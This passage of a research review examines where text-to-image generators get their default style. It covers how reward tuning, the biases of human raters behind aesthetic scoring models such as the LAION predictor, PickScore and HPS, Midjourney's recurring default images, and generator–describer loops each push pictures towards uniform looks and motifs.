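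A stronger experiment would tune one generator four ways, using either the original or the corrected HPS-v2.1 as the reward, and either ordinary GRPO or DRIFT's two reward-preserving changes as the training method. All four models would stop at the same KL divergence from the reference model. People who knew nothing about the training would describe the look of the pictures, and another group would judge their variety. It would also help if researchers who hadn't proposed a remedy ran the tests, since researchers tend to know their own method's settings best.

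One result from the DRIFT experiments suggests that look and variety can change separately. On a larger set of 100 prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, the mean DreamSim distance was 0.75 for the untuned generator, 0.41 after ordinary GRPO and 0.63 after DRIFT. Liu and colleagues also used a standard statistic called FID to measure how far each model's pictures, as a group, had moved from those of the untuned generator. FID was 23.7 for ordinary GRPO and 22.1 for DRIFT. DRIFT therefore restored more than half of the lost variety, but its pictures were still almost as far from the originals as those from ordinary GRPO. FID reflects subject matter as well as style, so the remaining difference is not necessarily a glossier look.

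## Whose taste the scoring models carry

Most of these experiments used a scoring model in place of human judges. If the resulting style is an inherited preference, it matters whose preference it was and how accurately the scores reflected it. The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used to select training images and to reward generators.

### The ratings behind one predictor

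Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to release open datasets. One of them, LAION-5B, links 5.86 billion images on the web to their captions. LAION used an aesthetic predictor to find the attractive ones. Schuhmann explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that the predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The first version was trained on only 5,000 rated images, all from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection of AI-generated pictures, so LAION first ranked images from the web using people's opinions of synthetic ones.

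The predictor doesn't work on the image directly. CLIP, the network that calculates CLIP scores, first turns the image into an embedding made up of the numbers e_1 to e_n. The predictor then computes

score = w_1 · e_1 + w_2 · e_2 + … + w_n · e_n + c

Training on the ratings sets the weights w and the constant c. Because the formula is linear, the same change in the embedding adds the same amount to any image's score. If soft lighting shifts the embedding similarly for a portrait and a street scene, both gain about the same number of points, even if raters liked soft lighting only in portraits.

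For the second version, Schuhmann added more ratings from SAC, as well as ratings of photographs from an online contest, taken from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), and of logos, taken from LAION-Logos. He also tried more complex networks. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear model because he liked its ranking of LAION-5B best, so the predictor reflects a little of his own taste as well as the raters'.

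In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) worked out who had supplied the ratings. They used the announcement, the code and data repositories, the paper on AVA and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains what he did.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of the training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
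| Raters | Users of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Median number of ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| What a mark measured | Quality relative to a contest theme | Liking for the image itself | Liking for the image itself |

A typical SAC image was rated by only one person, so its average rating was that person's opinion. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 per cent of all ratings. SAC's documentation warns that its participants were mostly Western and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Taylor and colleagues infer that AVA's raters were also mostly Western, based on the contest site's language and who had internet access at the time, but they had no survey of the raters to confirm this.

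The three sets of marks measure different things. A contest voter who gave a photograph 7 was comparing it with other entries on a theme, such as skyscapes. AVA's creators found that entries on negative themes such as fear tended to get lower marks, and that photographs on which voters disagreed were often unconventional. The predictor learned only from the averages, so a photograph that everyone marked 5 counted the same as one that split voters evenly between 2 and 8.

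Schuhmann chose the predictor's model and mix of datasets by eye, but most of the training images were labeled with the average of about 200 strangers' votes. Taylor and colleagues give those voters too little weight when they conclude that he designed the predictor to his own taste.

### What the predictor selected

Taylor and colleagues studied what the predictor scores highly by examining the roughly 1.2 billion LAION-5B images that had English captions and scored at least 4.5. They also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mainly modern Western art.

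Web images with captions mentioning women scored above 6.5 more often than chance would predict, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people did so less often. Above that score, "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" or "gays" in 102, and "non-binary" in none. Captions are an imperfect guide to what pictures show, since people often leave out what they take for granted.

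About 97 per cent of the museum images that scored 6 or more (3,180 of 3,284) came from five departments: Asian Art, Photographs, European Paintings, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints. Those departments supplied only 45 per cent of all the museum images. About 21 per cent of the European paintings scored 6 or more, but only 7 of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images did.

Taylor and colleagues see this as a bias towards Western and Japanese art. As they partly acknowledge, this is hard to separate from a bias towards flat pictures, because many of the low-scoring departments hold objects such as vases and armour. Of the 177 museum images that scored at least 6.5, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, and 55 were by two landscape printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige.

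WikiArt gives clearer evidence about style, since its pictures are mostly paintings. The median score was 5.97 for cityscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with only one of Picasso's 762. A predictor that learned mostly from contest photographs could well favour realism, as Taylor and colleagues suggest. Retraining it on each set of ratings separately would test that explanation.

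Schuhmann reports that Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on the images that scored 5 or more, about 600 million of the 2.37 billion with English captions. The model therefore learned what an ordinary picture looks like from images already selected by aesthetic score.

A filter that keeps a quarter of the images can at most roughly quadruple the share of any one kind, which happens if every image of that kind passes, but it can also cut that share to zero. A threshold of 5 would exclude more than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings and fewer than half of its cityscapes, so it would have made abstract art rarer without removing it. The caption results are weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion, because the 6.5 threshold keeps only about one English-captioned image in 3,800.

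Kang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a LAION aesthetic predictor. That model is a later release in the V1 series, so its training images had probably been selected using a version of the same predictor.

### What newer raters were asked

Newer scoring models learned mostly from comparisons between AI-generated images, and their developers gave raters different instructions. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes several of these instructions. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, comes from website visitors who were told to click the image they personally preferred. Raters for the HPS series ranked four images at a time on a mixture of personal appeal, image quality and agreement with the prompt. ImageReward's raters first described each image and gave it numerical marks, then ranked four images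 by agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

HPSv3 used a more selective pool of raters. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 89 per cent of them were between 18 and 40. The developers accepted only people whose judgments matched those of professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. High agreement in such a dataset is partly due to the raters and pairs the developers excluded. A scoring model trained on it learns from easy cases and has to extrapolate to pairs that people would disagree about.

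The Arena scoring model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* learned from a far more open group, the voters on a public leaderboard.

To test whether instructions matter, Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone also rated how attractive each face was. The main analysis compared only the real photographs in each group, so flaws in generated images couldn't explain the result.

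Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher whether they were asked to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), so their judgments of technical quality partly reflected looks. The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic instruction, although the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.028).

In a simulated leaderboard built from these rankings, attractive AI-generated faces scored 124 points above less attractive real ones. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the AI-generated faces would win about 67 per cent of comparisons between the two groups.

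The same tendency appears in scoring models. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features separately, such as bushy eyebrows or an oval face. One feature was "attractive", based on labels people had given to a large set of celebrity photographs. "Attractive" correlated more strongly than any other feature with the scores from PickScore, MPS (another scoring model trained on human comparisons), HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68.

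For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when each image had its own detailed caption. ImageReward's instructions may explain this, but its dataset also differed from the others in many other ways.

Several of these scoring models build on CLIP, which showed no such pattern, so the tendency probably came from the preference data. Mannering and colleagues also use the LAION predictor as a control, and it showed no clear pattern either. But it is a poor control because it learned from human ratings, although they chose it on the grounds that it did not learn from human preferences.

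The effect was smaller in real photographs. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in score. That share is modest, but tuning can magnify small differences in reward.

Mannering and colleagues traced the bias in generated images with ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a score and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Their prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and the score was HPSv2.1. With the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness, estimated by a separate program on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 scores also rose, although they should have fallen as the images departed from the prompt. In another experiment, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 also made its faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

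*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that when pictures differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, those of White subjects generally scored highest on both HPS and ImageReward. Using ReNO with either score made pictures of people from different groups converge on White subjects. The study also found that pictures matching common real-world patterns scored higher, much as typicality bias would predict.

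### When the user wants an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues tested whether scoring models reward deliberately unattractive pictures when the prompt calls for them. They took 300 ordinary image captions and used a language model to rewrite each one as a prompt that included two to four qualities raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Several generators then made a picture from each original caption and each rewritten prompt. A scoring model rated both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and passed if it gave the higher score to the picture that followed the prompt better. The researchers used another AI model to identify that picture, and its results agreed well with people's judgments.

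The table shows these results alongside the correlations for attractive faces. In the last column, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| Scoring model | Correlation with facial attractiveness | Recognizing the requested unattractive picture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 0.709 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.713 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.385 |
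| CLIP, without preference training | 0.27 or less | 0.810 |

CLIP did better than every model trained on human preferences, so the prompts were not too difficult for such models. HPSv3 did worse than guessing, which means it tended to favour the picture that ignored the request. PickScore has one of the strongest biases towards attractive faces, but it is among the better models at recognizing when a user asked for an unattractive picture. A single scale from "biased" to "neutral" would not capture both of PickScore's results.

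Requests for negative emotions produced similar failures. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people, changing only their expressions. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19 per cent of the time. HPSv2 did so 70 per cent of the time, and BLIP, an image-and-text model without preference training, 96 per cent.

They also collected 2,928 photographs that were blurred, grainy or badly exposed on purpose, and used a generator to make a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures an average of 5.9 points higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the photograph's style. It gave Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* a score of 5.23.

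These tests show that some scoring models override what the user asked for, but not whether the original raters would have done the same. The judges decided which picture fitted the prompt, whereas Pick-a-Pic's raters chose the one they preferred. A rater who saw a request for a blurry, badly lit street might still have chosen the sharp picture. If so, PickScore would reflect its raters accurately but still be a bad guide to what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. If the raters would have chosen the blurry picture, the error is in the scoring model.

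### An average may suit few people

Even a perfectly accurate scoring model can only output an average. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) examined how well average scores match individual tastes. They showed 165 new people pairs of photographs from AADB, a dataset that already had average aesthetic ratings, and asked which photograph in each pair they enjoyed more. Participants could also answer that they enjoyed both or neither, or that the two were too different to compare. Each person judged 20 pairs that everyone saw and 80 that nobody else saw.

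The old averages predicted between 29 and 58 per cent of each person's answers, and for 12 people they did worse than random guessing. These figures are generous, because Goree and colleagues chose the rule for counting near-ties that made the old averages look most accurate.

New average scores, calculated from the participants' own answers, correlated at only 0.27 with the old ones. Part of the gap may come from the question, since the first raters judged a photograph's "aesthetic" and the new ones said what they enjoyed. But the new scores also suited some participants much better than others. They predicted between 50 and 79 per cent of a person's answers, depending on the participant, even though they were calculated from those same answers. Demographic factors did not generally explain whom the averages suited, so a more representative group of raters would not necessarily make the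 average fit individuals better.

Averaging can also favour pictures that are nobody's first choice. Suppose half the raters give glossy pictures 9 and matte ones 3, the other half do the reverse, and everybody gives a bland compromise 6.5. Glossy and matte pictures each average 6, so a generator that maximizes the average rating will make only the compromise.

Pairwise comparisons treat this case differently. If people always click the picture they would rate higher, each of the three styles wins half its comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model scores them equally. If people are less reliable when two pictures appeal to them almost equally, the compromise gains a slight advantage. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own ratings as the scores, the compromise wins about 52 per cent of its comparisons against either rival. That advantage would give it 76 per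 cent of the output under a KL penalty with a beta of 0.05, if the reference model produced the three styles equally often.

### Changing the curators

If generators inherit their style from people, training them on different people's taste should change that style. The best-known attempt is FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs released with the company Krea on 31 July 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, 2025). It was meant to avoid the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), a commentary on the release, describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur.

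Krea's explanation of that look resembles the example of the bland compromise. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarizes Krea's view that mixing different people's tastes leads to simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and uniform colour. Krea instead tuned the generator towards one artistic direction, using fewer than a million carefully chosen examples. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the company deliberately used mode collapse at this stage, giving up variety to concentrate the output on a style it liked.

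Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announced that the new model had overcome the oversaturated look, but this is the developer's own description. Guo and colleagues, who had no stake in the model, compared it with FLUX.1-dev and a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned by DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score. They measured how much each generator's HPSv3 score fell when the prompt asked for unattractive qualities, scoring the pictures made with and without that request against the original caption. A larger fall suggests that the generator did more of what the user wanted. The score fell by 4.4 points for FLUX.1 Krea, 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev and 1.1 for the DanceGRPO version. FLUX.1 Krea was also better than the other two at producing angry and sad faces.

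This is consistent with inheritance, but Krea changed more than the taste. Guo and colleagues report that FLUX.1 Krea started from a "raw" version of the generator that had not received the same aesthetic tuning as FLUX.1-dev. They suggest that its flexibility could come from this starting point, from lighter tuning, or from a less generalized taste. A proper test would be to tune the raw model twice in the same way, once on Krea's choices and once on choices from a large mixed group, and ask people who didn't know which was which to describe the results.

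Lee, Millon and colleagues describe Krea's next generator in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. They argue that aesthetic predictors introduce hidden biases, for example by treating deliberate motion blur as a defect. They used quality scores only to discard extremely poor images, and removed AI-generated pictures from the first stage of training. For tuning, they trained an aesthetic reward on judgments from in-house annotators who knew the generator's habits.

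Choosing the annotators did not remove the pressure towards uniformity. Krea 2 includes a language model that expands a user's short prompt into a detailed one. Lee and colleagues trained this model with rewards for the quality of the resulting images, and it tended to settle on a single safe house style. They added a reward for visual differences among images from the same prompt and had to keep it throughout training, because variety quickly fell whenever the reward's weight became too small.

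*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate "portrait reward" that optimizes facial attractiveness along with realistic skin and hair. Unnoticed bias among raters can't fully explain any preference for attractive faces in that generator, since the developers made attractiveness a goal.

Tuning a generator to each user would avoid averaging people's tastes. Guo and colleagues mention Jin and Chua's work on adapters, small add-ons to a generator that learn one person's taste, but that work did not cover requests for deliberately degraded pictures. Goree and colleagues tested an earlier method that predicts a person's ratings from a few examples, and found that it too served some people significantly better than others.

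### How faithful is the inheritance?

For any picture, the difference between how much a particular user likes it and the score it receives has two parts:

user's liking − score = (user's liking − raters' average liking) + (raters' average liking − score)

The gap between a user's rating and the scoring model's score combines the difference in taste between the user and the raters with the model's error in predicting the raters' average. Suppose that, on a common scale, a user would give an oily "minimalist" poster 3, the raters would have averaged 5, and the scoring model gives it 8. Taste accounts for 2 of the 5 points between the user and the model, and error accounts for the other 3. More votes from the same kinds of people can reduce the error but not the difference in taste.

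The evidence that scoring models faithfully inherit human taste is strongest for attractive faces. People prefer them even when choosing between real photographs. Four scoring models trained on human choices show this preference more strongly than any other facial bias tested, and a generator tuned on one of those models shifts toward more attractive faces. The 47 people tested were not the ones whose choices trained the models, so the match between human and model preferences is indirect.

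Mannering and colleagues have also devised a correction that subtracts most of the effect of attractiveness from a score. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. If raters do favour attractive faces, the corrected score reflects their choices less accurately, though it may measure image quality better.

It is less clear that gloss reflects the raters' taste. They probably liked some of it, but Chen and colleagues' evaluators rarely chose the Flow-GRPO model for variety. The preference for sharp, cheerful pictures when the prompt asks for something else could be taste or error. Settling it would take a new study in which the original raters, or people recruited in the same way, compared the disputed pictures under the original instructions.

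A tuned generator also inherits raters' taste less faithfully than the scoring model's accuracy on ordinary pictures would suggest. Tuning rewards high scores equally whether people like the picture or the scoring model overrates it. If raters' average liking and the scoring model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across pictures, then error accounts on average for half of a high-scoring picture's lead over the mean. The score would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with raters' average liking, which could look like good accuracy in a test on ordinary pictures.

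## What generators produce by default and when left to run

Scoring models show what tuning rewards, but not what a finished generator makes when the prompt specifies little or when another program writes the prompts. Researchers have examined both situations, and in both, unrelated starting points led to similar pictures. This similarity alone doesn't establish that the generators have aesthetic preferences.

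### Prompts that Midjourney may not recognize

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied Midjourney, a commercial image service. They define default images as pictures that closely resemble one another even though their prompts are unrelated. These pictures share a subject as well as a style.

The researchers wanted prompts that a user might type but that Midjourney might not recognize. They looked up each candidate in a search tool covering about 5.8 billion captioned web images and favoured prompts that were rare or missing there. This check was indirect because Midjourney's training images are unknown. They settled on 130 prompts in six groups.

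| Group | Prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | 20 | Shelan Creswell, Aziel Vartani |
| Corrupted words | 20 | Greagoft, Shuttastfr |
| Web addresses | 20 | www.quora.com |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | 40 | hevonen (horse), gubat (forest) |
| Strings known to cause glitches in language models | 10 | Run-together software labels |
| Syllables and abbreviations | 20 | bcd, gsod |

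The researchers ran each prompt once on version 6.1, with the setting for artistic flair at zero, and got four pictures per prompt, 520 in all. Two of the researchers sorted the pictures by eye and identified ten default images. One, which they named Lady-Birdhead, shows a woman with a bird on her head.

Every run used the same seed, the number that normally fixes a generator's starting noise. If a generator gets almost nothing from the prompt, the same noise should lead to much the same picture each time. When Simonen and colleagues kept the prompt and changed the seed, they got different default images, which shared only some motifs and which they say a viewer might not connect. Mode collapse in the tuning experiments was nearly the opposite, since pictures from one prompt stayed alike when the noise changed. The ten default images are therefore good evidence that Midjourney got very little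 from the prompts, but poor evidence that it can make only a few kinds of picture.

Some of the prompts were also more closely related than they look. All 20 corrupted words begin with "Grea" or "Shutta". Text-to-image systems usually split an unfamiliar word into shorter, known pieces, so these words probably shared some pieces. This overlap doesn't explain the pictures that recurred across different groups.

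### Changing the style without changing the motif

The Finnish word "kinkku" means ham, but in Midjourney it triggered default images. When Simonen and colleagues added phrases such as "in the style of cubism" and "oil on canvas" to the prompt, the look changed accordingly but the motif stayed the same.

The likely reason is that these prompts specified a style but no usable subject. Midjourney had learned what cubist pictures look like, so it could produce that style, but it fell back on its default subjects. An ordinary prompt such as "a teapot" instead specifies the subject and leaves the style open.

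Motif and style are therefore better treated as separate tendencies. When the picture turned cubist, a count of recurring subjects would have shown no change, while a measure of style would have shown a large one. The two may also have different causes. Raters can prefer glossy pictures to matte ones without having any opinion about birds on women's heads, so a recurring bird is little evidence of what causes a recurring gloss.

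The motif's survival is also weak evidence of a preference for it, because a generator can follow a request for cubism and still draw a woman and a bird. When Simonen and colleagues put the unknown words into longer prompts with familiar ones, Midjourney drew the familiar things and the default images disappeared. By contrast, the gloss of the tuned FLUX.1-dev models persisted even when the prompt asked for another style.

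Combining two of the triggering prompts still produced default images, but combining all 20 from a group rarely did. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar images from the same prompt. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 produced more surreal or abstract ones, although these also included floating objects and portraits merged with plants or animals. So style changed more between versions than motifs did. The tests were small and the researchers judged the results by eye, so they show that motif and style can vary separately, but not how often this happens.

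### Default images in everyday use

To find out whether default images occur outside such tests, Simonen and colleagues collected about 6.3 million prompts from four Midjourney channels on the chat platform Discord. They removed duplicates and prompts longer than 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images made between July 2022 and March 2025.

They converted each picture into a CLIP embedding and grouped pictures whose embeddings were very close, keeping groups of three or more. They then discarded any group in which one word appeared in at least half the prompts, since pictures of the same subject, such as dragons, naturally look alike. They also removed groups whose prompts had similar meanings, such as "labrador" and "dog". This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, about 5 per cent of the total. Half the groups had five pictures or fewer, and the largest had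 100.

Typical motifs were a person climbing an endless staircase, a town on a floating island, diffuse areas of colour, and what seemed to be the same person again and again. Midjourney's major versions had different default images, although versions 3 and 4 shared some. None of the ten from the manual test appeared. Simonen and colleagues expected this because most users' pictures start from random seeds. The absence of those ten is further evidence that the fixed seed shaped them.

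The 5 per cent figure does not measure how often Midjourney produces a default image. Simonen and colleagues chose their thresholds after comparing more than 100 sets of clusters, and they warn against applying the figure to Midjourney as a whole. Short prompts also specify less than long ones. The researchers did not run the same procedure on photographs taken by people, which would have shown how many lookalikes with unrelated captions to expect in any large collection. Some cases are ambiguous even to a person. The researchers count a picture for the prompt "modernika" as a default image, but a user could take it for a fantasy character of that name.

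In a separate survey, 48 people saw four pictures, each with a prompt, and rated their satisfaction with each picture from 1 to 7. The researchers had generated two of the pictures from prompts in which an invented word replaced part of the text, but they showed participants the original wording. In one, the invented word replaced a raven, yet the picture looked almost as if it contained one, and it averaged 4.9. In the other, it replaced leaves and flowers, the mismatch was more obvious, and the picture averaged 2.6. A picture made from an unaltered prompt averaged 4.6, and a default image averaged 2.4.

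People evidently disliked this default image as a response to the prompt. This makes it slightly harder to explain the image as something raters wanted. The evidence is weak because participants judged the picture and the prompt together, and an aesthetic predictor might still give the picture alone a high score. Each condition also had only one picture, so some of the differences could come from the particular pictures.

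### A generator and a describer in a loop

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) built a version of the children's game of telephone from two models. Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, made a picture from a prompt. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, then wrote a description of up to 50 words, which became the next prompt. Neither model's weights changed.

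Hintze and colleagues started the loop from 100 prompts that a search program had selected to be as different from one another as possible. They ran each prompt at seven temperature settings, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. A higher temperature makes LLaVA's choice of words more random. One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents. The first picture showed what could be a politician in front of a newspaper, later ones showed people reading in a library, and the last showed a luxurious red room.

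At every temperature, the descriptions quickly moved away from the original prompt. The change between rounds levelled off after about 20 rounds. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 clusters, which they call "visual elevator music" and which include stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and food.

The runs clearly converged, but the count of 12 clusters is less certain. The clustering method, k-means, assigns every description to a cluster whether or not natural clusters exist, and a rule of thumb sets the number of clusters at the point where adding more stops helping much. The same rule gave between 14 and 20 clusters when applied to each temperature separately, more than it gave for all seven together. Some clusters are also broad, including one that covers both landscapes and animals. The paper's abstract describes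 the final pictures as "nearly identical", which is too strong for a set that includes lighthouses, sports scenes and kitchens.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the similarity between successive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second round onward. This alone does not show that different runs converge, because each run could change slightly every round and still end somewhere different. Hintze and colleagues compared the end points of many runs, which is better evidence of convergence.

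They also paired each of four generators with each of four describing models and started every pair from 40 prompts. After 100 rounds, the pictures had again settled into clusters, with slight differences between pairs. One of the generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was the untuned reference model in the tuning experiments, so the loop can converge without fine-tuning on human scores. However, an aesthetic filter may have shaped that generator's training images.

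In some longer runs of 1,000 rounds, the picture reached after 100 rounds generally seemed to keep reappearing. Hintze and colleagues also mention occasional switches between motifs, but say that they explored this only superficially. According to a press release that Milton reproduces in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a run could stay on one generic motif for several hundred rounds and then suddenly move to another.

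### Why the loop settles

PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reported that generators converge in this way "when left to their own devices". The phrase suggests that the generators were following their own preferences without instructions, but Stable Diffusion XL received new instructions from LLaVA in every round.

Each round also loses and adds information, because a 50-word description leaves out most of a picture and the generator has to fill the gaps in the next one. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives the example of a loop that starts with the prompt "a happy day". The generator adds details consistent with the prompt, the describer mentions some of them, and the generator adds more in the next picture. The subject can therefore change completely even though every picture fits its description.

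A process like this can settle on certain subjects even if nothing favours them. Suppose that whenever the loop loses its subject, it moves to a new one at random, with every subject equally likely. In the long run,

share of rounds spent on subject i = (1 / loss_i) / (sum of 1 / loss over all subjects)

where loss_i is the chance of losing subject i in any one round. If the loop loses a lighthouse once in 500 rounds and a crowded market once in 10, it will spend 50 times as many rounds on lighthouses as on markets. Lighthouses dominate because they survive being put into words and drawn again. The generator in this example could be a perfect illustrator that draws exactly what it is told, with all the losses coming from the describer.

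The same example accounts for the sudden switches. With a loss rate of 1 in 500, a lighthouse has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 100 rounds, so it will usually look like a permanent end point. Over 1,000 rounds, the loop has an 86 per cent chance of losing it at least once.

Experiments with people show how much describing images in words can affect which ones become common. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) had people pass along patterns on a grid of 49 red and white squares. In some chains, each person memorized a pattern and redrew it. In others, one person described the pattern and the next drew it from the description. The most common patterns in the chains with descriptions were easy to name, such as stripes, squares and checkerboards. Checkerboards seemed to appear only in those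 chains. They appeared there because they were easier to convey in words than irregular patterns, not because people had come to like them.

Kumar and colleagues also explain the theory behind such chains. If everyone interprets what they receive using Bayes' rule and shares the same prior (the expectations they held beforehand), the chain eventually produces each pattern with the probability that the prior assigns to it. If people have different priors for pictures and for words, both affect the outcome. Even under these assumptions, the chain reveals what people expect, which may differ from what they prefer. The assumptions may not hold for image generators, since *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns against neglecting the differences between neural networks and Bayesian learners.

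LLaVA's instructions probably influenced the end points as well. Hintze and colleagues told it to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could easily lead it to call an overcast harbour brooding and help to produce storms and dramatic lighting. They did not report trying a plainer instruction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that when language models rewrote one another's texts in chains, the texts converged more strongly on common end points under open-ended instructions than under restrictive ones.

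In the tests with 16 pairs of models, the choice of describer explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round. The choice of generator explained 0.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. This weakens the case for reading the end points as the generator's preferences, but it doesn't show that the generator hardly matters. Hintze and colleagues measured change in the describer's own text, so differences in how the describers write would affect the result directly. They also measured the size of the changes, not which motif each run reached, and about 85 per cent of the variation remained unexplained.

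Hintze attributes the motifs "to a large degree" to a bias in the training data, which reflects what people choose to photograph. This extends the pretraining explanation of default style to subject matter, and it is plausible for lighthouses and cathedrals. The paper is less consistent, since it also attributes the convergence to "fundamental architectural constraints". Its experiments don't separate the two explanations because Hintze and colleagues did not change the training data, which they propose as future work.

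### Running the loop with and without tuning

A more direct test of fine-tuning would be to run the loop twice, once with a reference model and once with a tuned version of it, keeping the describer, instructions, starting prompts and guidance scale fixed. No published study appears to have done this with an image generator. Hintze and colleagues tested four generators, including one called playground-v2-aesthetic, but they treated it as a separate generator and not as a tuned version of one of the others.

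Perez and colleagues developed a way of measuring end points in text that could be adapted for this purpose. They ran each chain for 50 rounds and fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final value = I + s · initial value

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the value at which the process would come to rest. This is the starting value that the line predicts will not change, I / (1 − s), where I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. The flatter the line, the less the starting point matters and the stronger the attractor. This definition assumes nothing about priors or preferences. Perez and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a language model can change both the position and the strength of an attractor.

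People who didn't know which generator made each picture could rate its gloss from 0 to 10. Suppose the reference model's line is 3 + 0.4 · initial, which puts its attractor at 5. If the tuned model's line is 5.6 + 0.3 · initial, its attractor is at 8, so tuning has moved the end point towards gloss. This shift would support inherited rater preference if raters independently favour gloss. If the tuned model's line is instead 4.5 + 0.1 · initial, the attractor is still at 5, but glossy and matte starting pictures end up much closer together. Tuning would then have narrowed the results without making them glossier on average, as mode collapse predicts.

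If both generators gave the same line, the end point would have to come from something they share, such as their pretraining data or the describer. Repeating the test with other describers would help distinguish between these sources.

The loop is also better for studying motifs than styles, because gloss can carry over from one picture to the next only if the description mentions it. If the describer listed only objects and their positions, each picture's finish would come from the generator alone, and we would learn little more about its style from the hundredth round than from an ordinary prompt of the same kind. The two models would reinforce each other if the describer wrote about gleaming surfaces, and a slight tendency in either could become strong after 100 rounds.

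### What closed products hide

Such a comparison requires access to the model before and after tuning, but Midjourney's users have neither the weights nor a description of the training data. *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes "the Midjourney look" to preference learning, the use of human judgments in training. This is a reasonable guess, because the same kind of training has produced a recognizable look in open models, but pictures from the finished service can't rule out the original training images, later supervised training or a product setting as the cause. For instance, Midjourney lets users adjust how much artistic flair it adds, and the users who made the Discord pictures could change this setting.

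Simonen and colleagues write that some commercial systems rewrite prompts without showing the user, and that they could not tell whether Midjourney's platform does so. If a language model turned "a teapot" into "a gleaming porcelain teapot in warm cinematic light", even a generator with no default gloss would make a glossy teapot. The model that rewrites prompts can also develop its own default style, as Krea 2's prompt-expanding model did when it drifted towards a single house style during training.

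Rewriting a prompt can also hide a default image. If a language model translated "kinkku" to "ham" before passing it on, the generator would receive an ordinary request and the default image would disappear, even though the generator had not changed. Midjourney produced default images for common Finnish words, which suggests that it was not translating them effectively, though it may still have altered them.

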